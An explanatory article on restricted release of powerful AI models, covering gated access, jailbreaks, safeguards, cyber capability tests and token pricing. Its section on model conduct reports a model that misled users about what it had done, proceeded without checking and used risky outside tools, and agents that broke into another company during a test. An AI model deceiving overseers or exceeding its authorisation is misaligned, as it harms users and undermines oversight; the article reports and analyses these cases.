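# Restricted release of powerful AI models: private leasing, token prices and who gets access

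## Ways to release a model, from internal use to free download

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would sell only to about 50 organisations. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software that the company wanted defenders to have it first. In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic listed eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

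In a restricted release, a developer sells or lends access to a model only to customers that it or a government has approved, and does not offer the model to the public. This falls between keeping a model for the developer's own staff and publishing it for anyone to download.

### Weights, tokens and safeguards

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are adjusted during training until the model produces useful text. The American company OpenAI built GPT-2 in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 a year later with 175 billion. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model, copy it, or train it further to change its behavior, which is called fine-tuning. Everyone else has to send requests to someone who has the file.

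In most commercial use, the customer's software sends text over the internet to the developer's servers through an application programming interface, or API, and the servers return text. Developers bill by the token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic set a list price for Mythos Preview of $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. At those prices, having the model read two million tokens of program code and write 100,000 tokens of findings would cost $62.50.

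Developers safeguard a model by training it to refuse some requests and by running classifiers, separate AI systems that scan the traffic and stop the main model from answering when a request looks dangerous. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, often just a cleverly worded series of requests. Anthropic has conceded that it probably cannot rule out every jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

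Filters are hard to design because so much advanced work is dual use, meaning that the same ability serves defence and attack. A request that helps a hospital find a security hole in its network would help a thief just as well. Another problem is distillation, where a rival can copy part of a model's ability by training a new model on its answers, without seeing the weights.

### The release gradient and structured access

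Much of the vocabulary for these arrangements comes from two works that predate the current generation of models. One is *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) by Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. Solaiman objected to sorting models into open and closed, and set out six levels instead: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (the public can use the model through a website or app), cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and code are also public. Each step towards openness makes outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control. Solaiman treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or even a download. In these terms, Mythos Preview was released through gated API access, and Anthropic called it a "gated research preview" on its product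 page, *Claude Project Glasswing*.

A year earlier, Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, had explained in *Structured Access* (2022) why a developer might prefer this to publishing some parts of a model and withholding others. A model is both information, in the form of a file people can copy, and a tool they can use. Shevlane proposed letting people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building. Shevlane argued that partial publication fails because no amount of information permits only the good uses. One example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could get no text from it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them the full chatbot.

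Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what, through software filters or procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own copy, either of which would let them bypass the use controls. Both sets are much easier to enforce when the model runs on the developer's servers than on a customer's machine.

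### Five forms of release

| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff | Anything, including deleting the model | Harm the model has already done inside the company |
| Restricted release | Customers whom the developer or a government has approved | Monitor use, change the terms, cut off a customer | Results that customers have already taken away |
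| Staged release | A group that grows in planned steps, then everyone | Delay or cancel the next step | Any step that published weights |
| Safeguarded general release | Anyone who signs up or pays | Monitor use, adjust the filters, ban accounts, withdraw the model | Answers that slipped past the filters |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with the hardware to run the model | Decline to publish the next version | The publication itself |

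Developers nearly always deploy a model internally first, and outsiders may not know about it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, staff had an early version from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Before giving them access, the company spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour, a step it had never taken before, because it feared damage to its own infrastructure. Developers also keep versions that they never release to customers. Anthropic, for example, ran some of its tests on a "helpful only" version with no safeguards.

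In a restricted release, the developer also gives outsiders access under contract. The Glasswing terms confined partners to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic could end a partner's access at any time. But it could not take back a list of flaws that a partner had saved or an exploit that the model had written. Solaiman notes that a developer cannot fully tell whether approved users are sharing passwords or screens with people it never vetted, though restricting access still makes it harder for those people to use the model.

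Developers have released both hosted models and weights on a staged timetable. The timetable holds only while the weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and planned to release the weights afterward. Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked 12 days later.

A safeguarded general release opens the model to everyone but blocks or reroutes requests that involve its riskiest abilities. The main example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which went on sale in June 2026. When its classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model answers instead. Because the model stays on servers, the developer can tighten or loosen these filters after launch. The developer can also switch the model off for all customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 before restoring it.

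After release, a host can limit how fast customers use a model, spot odd activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and retire the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026). A developer that releases open weights can do none of this to a downloaded copy. Users can also remove the safeguards built into the copy. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Hosting does not fully prevent this, since other researchers stripped safeguards from a closed model through its developer's paid fine-tuning service. In that case, though, the developer could detect the attack and shut the account.

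People may still be unable to use a model that is free to download. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) that an openly licensed system can stay out of reach of most people because the data, computing power and expertise needed to run it are concentrated elsewhere.

### What a leaseholder gets

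Private leasing is the usual commercial form of restricted release. Customers pay by the token to use a model that stays on the servers of the developer or a cloud partner. Glasswing members, for example, could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers keep the model's output but never receive the weights, so they cannot run the model offline, retrain it as they please or continue using it after the lease ends.

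Someone who buys ordinary software gets a copy that runs on their own machine. The seller cannot see how they use it, and it usually keeps working even after a dispute between the two. A seller can add a licence key that expires, but Shevlane judges such locks less secure than keeping the software on a server, and the seller still cannot directly see how people use the product. Licensing a model's weights is closer to this kind of sale than to a lease. The licensee holds the file under a contract that sets the terms of use, so the owner can sue over a breach but cannot be sure of recovering every copy.

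In 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services, while other customers continued to use the model through OpenAI's API (OpenAI, 2020).

Leasing also lets the developer see the customer's work. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic, including traffic through cloud partners, on models at the level of Mythos Preview or above, which it calls Mythos-class, for 30 days to look for attacks. Anthropic has since loosened the rule. On the product page for a later model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, 30 days is the default, but eligible customers can use the model without the company retaining their data. Under the default terms, a bank that uses the model to search its own code for vulnerabilities therefore leaves a record of the search with its supplier. The developer, in turn, is exposed to distillation, in which a customer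 collects enough of the model's answers to train another model on them. Shevlane suggested quotas on the number of requests as one defence, and Anthropic now runs a classifier that looks for distillation attempts.

### Cases at the borders

GPT-2 is the standard example of staged release, but it did not start as one. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model for fear of fake news and spam, publish a much smaller one, and discuss the strategy again in six months. It did not commit to ever releasing the full model. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in an update that May, when it published a larger version and shared the two largest with selected partners.

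The partners' research informed the later steps. Cornell University researchers had people rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. Partly because the gap was small, OpenAI published the full weights in November. Others had released larger models by then, and OpenAI finished the staged release partly to give the field one complete test case. Shevlane does not count the staged release as structured access, because each stage put a file on people's own computers, where OpenAI had no control over it, and because a smaller model is worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

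OpenAI (2020) did not release GPT-3's weights. It admitted customers by application to a private beta and reviewed each product they built before it launched. One reason it gave was that it could not adjust access to a model after publishing it. The company said it would broaden access over time, so this was a staged release of a leased model, although at launch it looked like a restricted release.

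Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are harder to classify because they are one model. Anthropic (2026) described them as "two configurations" of it. Fable 5 was for everybody and had the full set of filters, while Mythos 5 was for approved defenders and had the cybersecurity filters lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, without the biology filters but with the cybersecurity ones. It seems sensible to treat a form of release as describing an offer, meaning the weights together with their filters and terms. A developer can then make several offers of the same weights at once. Anthropic has kept this arrangement, and now sells Fable 5.2 to anyone but requires security teams to apply for Mythos 5.2.

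Some models are available only inside a product. Midjourney, an image generator, let people type a request into a chat application and get a picture back, but not build on the model or examine it. This is a general release if anyone can sign up, though a narrow one, and Solaiman notes how little outside researchers can learn through such an interface. OpenAI's image model DALL·E 2 began the same way and gained an API seven months later.

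The last case shows that restricted and staged release can look nearly the same at first. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to around 20 companies on 26 June 2026. That day, the release looked much like Glasswing. Both gave a short list of approved firms access to a hosted model, and the US government knew about both plans in advance. The developers differed in what they said would come next, as OpenAI planned general availability "in the coming weeks", while Anthropic had written in April, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available".

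Willison (2026) quoted that sentence the same day, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, as the bad news for anyone who was not a trusted partner. Anthropic also stated an eventual goal of offering models of the same class to all users once the safeguards were good enough, but it set no date and decides for itself when they are. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations to the project and wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general access. Seven days later, it put Fable 5 on general sale and called the model's safeguards robust enough.

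Strictly, Anthropic kept its word, since it never put Mythos Preview itself on general sale. It instead released a newer model of comparable ability to the public, with filters. But a customer who had read the April announcement as a lasting exclusion, or the June one as a sign of a long wait, would have planned badly. Access to the less filtered versions also changed in October, when Anthropic stopped selecting partners one by one and set up a standing programme with three tiers, to which security teams can apply.

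## The case for withholding: misuse and a head start for defenders

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders what it called "a head start", meaning time with an ability before everyone else gets a comparable one. OpenAI made a similar case in August 2026 in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak is its programme for approved security customers. OpenAI warned that defenders had little time left to prepare, and proposed giving trusted users its strongest models before attackers could use such tools at scale.

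Set out step by step, the argument has five premises:

1. The model gives attackers abilities that they lack.
2. Safeguards are not yet strong enough to sell the model to everyone.
3. Defenders who get the model first can find and fix flaws with it.
4. The developer can keep access within the chosen group.
5. The head start lasts long enough to matter.

The conclusion needs all five premises, but the consequences of withholding depend on which one is false. If attackers already have the abilities, withholding the model inconveniences honest users and protects nobody. If the developer cannot keep access within the group, the result could be worse than a general sale, because some attackers would have the model while most defenders would not.

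### What attackers would gain

A high score on a hacking test is not enough to establish the first premise, because attackers must also be unable to get the same ability elsewhere at a similar price. Whether they can may differ between a government's hacking unit and a criminal with little training.

Anthropic's own evidence came from its red team, the staff who probe its models for dangerous abilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s Cybersecurity Capabilities* (ypyl, 2026) summarises their findings. Mythos Preview discovered zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, in operating systems, web browsers and closed-source programs. Some of its finds were long-standing bugs in the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, it built exploits that give an ordinary user administrator powers. It could also turn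 a publicly disclosed flaw into a working exploit without human help. On CyberGym, a benchmark of exploiting real software flaws, it scored 83.1%, against 66.6% for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work and attributed its abilities to general progress in understanding and reasoning about code. If that is right, any developer that builds a much better programming model should expect it to be much better at hacking too.

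Anthropic chose these examples, ran these tests and had a product to sell, so an independent check mattered a good deal. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which provided one, had been running hacking tests on models since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on the same terms. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

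The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens. Results were still improving at that limit, so the institute expected a larger budget to produce better ones.

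The simulated network had deliberate weak points and no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model did not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which covers industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary office-computing part, so the result does not necessarily mean it is bad at attacking industrial controls.

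The first of the sceptics' two replies was that other models did nearly as well on short tasks. UC Today points out that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of the institute's easier "apprentice" exercises, roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did better than the others on the long simulation, where a model has to chain many steps together. Real attacks work that way, so the long simulation is probably the better guide to what an attacker would gain.

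The more serious reply came from sceptics who reproduced some of Anthropic's published findings with small models that anyone can use. This undercuts the idea that only a restricted model can recognise such bugs. A skilled team could split a large program into pieces, run a cheap model over each one and check the results by hand, and a government's hacking unit could afford the labour. But people who repeat a published finding already know that a flaw exists, and often where, while the original search had to find it in a great deal of sound code. A fair comparison would also measure how often the small model flags sound code, since someone has to check every alarm. Finding a bug is also only part of an attack, and reproducing a discovery does not show that a small model could write the exploit or work through 22 steps of a network attack on its own.

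So the replications weaken the first premise more for expert attackers than for unskilled ones, who gain most from a model that does the whole job.

Later results strengthened the premise. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

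The clearest evidence on well-protected software comes from GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected customers on 5 November. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra, the company's general model, trained further to find and exploit flaws. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, classed as high severity. Firefox was a hard target because earlier AI models had already searched it and Mozilla had fixed what they found. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model also reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same testing system. NDTV reports that 588 of the 948 vulnerabilities were previously unknown.

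The Linux work cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is less than $1,300 per working exploit, which a criminal group could easily pay. These results concern software flaws, though, and the institute's doubt in April was about a different skill, getting past a security team that is watching its network.

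### Whether safeguards could do the job instead

The second premise is that developers cannot yet reliably block dangerous requests without hindering other users too much. If they could, they would not need to choose their customers. A stricter filter usually helps fewer attackers but refuses more defenders. OpenAI said that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It conceded that they also got in the way of harmless users, and offered those users a button to retry on a weaker model. By August 2026, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates on all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

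Jailbreaks make a general sale riskier because attackers can keep trying. In one of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. This is demanding because a model that resists 99.9% of attempts, each independent of the others, would have only about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of resisting 1,000 in a row. Monitoring can improve these odds by catching the attacker early. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as a possible risk. A vetted customer is identifiable and could lose its contract, while a banned member of the public can try to open another account.

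Both companies have since sold very capable models to everyone. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general sale in September, soon after giving it to a limited set of organisations. The obvious objection to withholding is that if safeguards were good enough for these models, restricted release should have ended.

The public version of Astra reviews code for security problems and writes patches, but OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* that it refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a flaw is real. Even approved customers can be refused. Daybreak's Blue tier gives defenders general models with looser filters, and its Red tier gives them models trained for security work. On the RemoteExploitBench test, ETV Bharat reports, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, and Astra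 with Blue access refused all of them.

The second premise is therefore now about particular abilities rather than whole models, and in that form it may stay true for a long time. Because hacking ability is dual use, no filter, however good, can tell from a request alone whether it comes from a criminal hacker or a penetration tester hired to break into a client's systems. Vetting shows who is asking and on whose authority. In April, by contrast, Anthropic treated the restriction as something to lift once the safeguards were ready.

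Some security researchers think the filters for approved defenders are still too strict. They say that Daybreak Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who strip the safeguards from open-weight models, according to the TechCrunch report that The Vanguard USA cites. The size of this disadvantage depends on how far those open models lag behind. OpenAI has responded by letting more people into the less restricted tier. On the day it launched GPT-6 Cyber, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Red customer.

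### Finding flaws and getting them fixed

Early access helps only if the model finds flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit, the defenders using it can fix the software, and the software's users install the fix.

This went well with Firefox. OpenAI sent Mozilla evidence, proposed patches and tests that reproduced each problem, and Mozilla soon began releasing fixes. The Linux work went more slowly. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, it had sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with candidate patches, and work on other fixes was still under way. A model can produce findings much faster than maintainers can review them.

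Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not updated. Mythos Preview is good at turning disclosed flaws into exploits, which speeds up these attacks, so a defender with early access who publishes hundreds of patches could leave slow organisations more exposed for a while. But the flaws already existed, and an attacker with a comparable model would eventually find many of them without announcing it. Early access at least lets defenders prepare a patch before anyone else knows about the flaw.

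The writer Drew Breunig noticed in the AI Security Institute's results that Mythos Preview got further the more tokens the testers spent. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes Breunig's conclusion that to secure a system, defenders must spend more tokens looking for exploits than attackers will. On this view, a head start is valuable because attackers spend almost nothing on comparable models for a while. Once they get such models, a defender with a small budget is vulnerable again. Shared software reduces the problem, since one thorough search of the Linux kernel benefits everyone who runs it.

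The test results also suggest that the organisations most at risk are not the ones with access. The institute showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, whereas Glasswing began with some of the world's largest companies. Anthropic argues that members' fixes will also reach small firms through the software the members maintain. That works for flaws in shared products, but it doesn't help a firm that never installs updates or has set up its own network badly. The institute accordingly advised organisations on basics such as regular updates, access controls and logging.

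### Keeping the lead

The fourth premise is that the developer can keep access within the chosen group. This requires that nobody steals the weights, that approved staff don't share their logins or misuse the model, and that vetting catches impostors. Whether a company can manage this across many organisations and their employees is a practical concern, because people without authorisation have already used Mythos.

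The fifth is that the head start lasts long enough for defenders to find a flaw, write and test a fix, and install it on the machines that need it. Whether it does depends on how soon models of comparable ability go on general sale or become free to download, and on how many organisations will have updated by then.

### What the companies' own safety rules required

Both companies have written rules for handling dangerous abilities, but neither company's rules settled who could buy these models.

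Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Anthropic said that the policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview. The abstract of the model's system card accordingly lists the tests related to the policy separately from the tests of cybersecurity skills. The company went further than its own rules required, which counts in its favour. But a voluntary restriction comes with no published test for when it should end, so outsiders had no agreed standard for judging the June decision to sell Fable 5.

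Under its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, OpenAI rates models in areas including biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The top two ratings are High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

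On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. The framework requires safeguards at that level even for use inside the company. OpenAI moved its testing into isolated environments, encrypted the model's weights, restricted its network access and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new standard. Automated monitors watched everything the model did with tools and could alert staff who could stop it. OpenAI also required Astra models to pass behavioural tests before employees could use them.

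None of these measures bans selling the model. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating for Astra on 3 September 2026 and began releasing the model the same day, although Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. In November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and sold it to selected customers. The rating describes what a model can do, and OpenAI itself then decides whether its safeguards are adequate for a particular release. A critic could call this a weaker rule than the word "critical" suggests.

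Astra refuses advanced attack work for the public, while OpenAI has relaxed those refusals in GPT-6 Cyber and relies on vetting, account security and monitoring, along with some remaining blocks on high-risk help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) lists protections against stolen credentials among these measures. They matter because someone who stole an approved customer's login would get Critical-level abilities with most of the refusals removed. OpenAI's safety rating for GPT-6 Cyber therefore depends heavily on the company's ability to keep access within the chosen group.

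### Biology

The second reason to withhold a model is that it could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research, to approved customers, and Anthropic planned to do the same with its version of Mythos for biologists. A High rating for biology does not by itself lead to restricted release. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 despite rating it High, a month after warning that its models were approaching that level.

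In biology, as in cybersecurity, strict filters obstruct legitimate researchers, because a would-be poisoner may ask similar questions. But the argument for giving defenders a head start is weaker in biology. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days and send the repair to millions of machines, whereas vaccines and treatments for a new pathogen take far longer to develop, make and distribute. Vetted scientists may produce useful defences, but they have no comparable list of flaws to work through before attackers catch up. The case for restriction in biology therefore rests mostly on preventing misuse and on giving legitimate researchers a model that will answer them, and the restriction has no obvious end date.

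Evidence about weapons is also harder to gather than evidence about cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute could let Mythos Preview attack a simulated network and count the steps it completed. No responsible tester would complete an attempt to make a weapon, so testers have to infer the danger from a model's knowledge and how well it helps with safer laboratory work.

### When the model's own conduct is the problem

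Apart from the risk of misuse by customers, a developer may hold back a model because it does things nobody asked for. Vetting customers helps much less with this problem, because a model that exceeds its instructions or gives a false account of what it did can harm even an honest, skilled customer.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026. The model was meant to succeed GPT-6 Astra, write better and handle complex jobs with less supervision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview, recounted in Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. The model sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also sometimes carried on with a task without checking with the user, and used outside tools and services when that could be risky.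 Tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. OpenAI gave no new release date, but it hopes to build later GPT-6 models on the same base.

Jain described a trade-off for OpenAI, which wants a model that keeps working when a task gets hard but also respects its limits. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to give up on work, but worse at staying within what the user had authorised. The two changes may well be connected, since a model that tries harder to finish a job has more chances to get around a deliberate obstacle.

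Over the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, models that use software tools on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. No customer was involved. In August, OpenAI paused some model work, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if abilities outpaced safety and alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals people intend. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

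OpenAI could in principle have offered GPT-6.1 Astra to a few experienced customers who would run it in isolation and check its work. That would have produced evidence about its faults under real conditions. But the model gave unreliable reports of its own actions, and customers would have relied partly on those reports to supervise it. Withholding it altogether seems more defensible, particularly as customers could still use GPT-6 Astra.

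With GPT-6 Cyber the two dangers overlap, because a security agent that strays beyond its assigned target may be breaking into a stranger's computer. OpenAI tested for this by putting a tempting but forbidden service within the model's reach. GPT-6 Cyber left it alone in 99.93% of tests without special safety instructions and in every test with them. GPT-5.6 Cyber did so in 94.49% of tests without the instructions. Any lapses would happen on the systems of approved customers and their neighbours, so OpenAI also recommends that customers run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and have a human oversee high-risk work.

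## What access costs: prices per token and what it costs to serve them

Customers who pass the vetting still pay by the token. In April 2026, Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview at five times that of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model it then sold to the public. By November, it charged the same for the restricted and public versions of its top model. OpenAI still charges more for some, but not all, of its restricted models.

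### List prices since April

The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, input first and output second. Cached input, which is text the developer's servers have recently processed and kept, costs much less. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card in force from 31 August, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* both list models that customers need approval to use alongside models anyone can buy.

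| Date (2026) | Model | Who can buy it | Input/output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anyone | $5/$25 | $0.50 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Approved customers | $25/$125 | $2.50 (assuming Anthropic's usual tenth) |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable anyone, Mythos approved customers | $10/$50 | $1.00 |
| August | GPT-5.6 Cyber | Approved customers | $12.50/$75 | $1.25 |
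| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable anyone, Mythos approved customers | $10/$50 | $0.25 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Anyone | $10/$50 | $1.00 |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Approved customers | $20/$100 | $2.00 |
| November | GPT-6 Rosalind | Approved customers | $15/$75 | $1.50 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable anyone, Mythos approved customers | $8/$40 | $0.20 |
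| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Anyone | $8/$40 | $0.40 |

Anthropic charges the same for the Fable and Mythos versions of each model. Approved customers can run Mythos 5.2 in a fast mode at $16/$80, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and the public pays the same for fast mode on Fable 5.2. CloudZero, a company that helps businesses track their cloud spending, reports that the two models' other prices also match. A security team therefore pays nothing extra to have the cybersecurity filters lifted, though Anthropic limits which customers it approves.

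OpenAI's prices are harder to interpret. In the spring, its Daybreak programme had no price list, and Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* noted that buyers could only ask for a scan or contact the sales team. By August, OpenAI was charging $75 per million output tokens for the Red tier's specialised models and $30 for the Blue tier. Park's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Cyber Makes Offensive AI a Premium Product Category* interpreted the gap as a bet on the market value of offensive ability.

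A simpler rule that fits more of the prices is that OpenAI charges extra for a specialised model but not for looser filters on a general one. Blue customers who use GPT-5.6 Sol pay the ordinary Sol rate, according to an OpenAI rate card for large companies. Astra for Law, a version of Astra set up for lawyers, also requires approval and costs the same as Astra, at least while a promotion lasts. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much as GPT-6 Astra and 2.5 times as much as the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The premium might recover the cost of the extra training from a small number of customers, or OpenAI may just be charging what those customers will pay.

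In other respects the companies sell restricted models on ordinary terms. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells GPT-5.6 Cyber at $13.75/$82.50. That is 10% above OpenAI's own price, the same as the usual surcharge for processing data in a chosen region.

Even Mythos Preview cost less than some earlier public models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro cost $150/$600, according to a price list kept by ScriptByAI, which is six times Mythos Preview's input price and nearly five times its output price. Anthropic charged $15/$75 for its general models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. High prices for the best models therefore predate restricted release, and the companies used to sell access to anyone who would pay.

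### What an agent's bill looks like

Most heavy use of these models comes from agents. An agent reads its instructions and some code, writes a short command, receives the result, and then sends the whole history back to the model before taking the next step. After a few dozen steps, it has already read nearly everything in its input. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, about 98.8% of Fable 5's tokens on a typical day are input.

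Caching lowers the price of sending the same text repeatedly. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the customer first pays 25% above the normal input price to store the text for five minutes, or 100% above it to store the text for an hour. On most Claude models, each later reading costs a tenth of the normal price, so five-minute storage saves money after one reading.

Suppose an agent uses a million tokens, 98% of them input, and that 90% of the input comes from the cache. Leaving out the storage surcharge, the bill is:

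| | Tokens | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 882,000 | $2.21 | $0.88 | $0.18 | $1.76 |
| Fresh input | 98,000 | $2.45 | $0.98 | $0.78 | $1.96 |
| Output | 20,000 | $2.50 | $1.00 | $0.80 | $2.00 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | $7.16 | $2.86 | $1.76 | $5.72 |

Between April and November the list price of Anthropic's restricted model fell by about two thirds, but this bill fell by three quarters. The bill fell further because in September Anthropic cut the price of reading cached text by 75% while keeping its base price. Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), expected the cut to make long-running agents cheaper to operate. Cached text fell from 31% of the bill on Mythos 5 to 10% on Mythos 5.2. Output is only 2% of the tokens but now makes up 45% of the bill.

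The total depends heavily on how much of the input the agent can reuse. On Mythos 5.2 it would be $8.64 with no caching, $2.52 if 80% of the input came from the cache, and $1.38 if 95% did. Adding the five-minute storage surcharge on the fresh text raises the $1.76 to $1.96. Anthropic also halves its prices for batch work, where the customer agrees to wait for the answers. This suits a job like scanning thousands of files once each, but it suits an agent less well because the agent would have to wait at every step of its loop.

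Buyers can't compare the cost of using two models from token prices alone, because one model may need many more tokens to finish the same job. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both list at $8/$40, yet OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI chose the comparison, but a cost gap that wide must come mostly from the number of tokens each model used, since their token prices are nearly identical.

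Long requests, such as those from an agent that keeps a large program in view, could cost a good deal more at OpenAI than the table suggests. OpenAI's rate card for large companies doubles the input price and raises the output price by half when a request has more than 272,000 input tokens. Use of its coding tool Codex is exempt for customers who sign in through ChatGPT. Anthropic charges its normal rate for requests of up to a million tokens.

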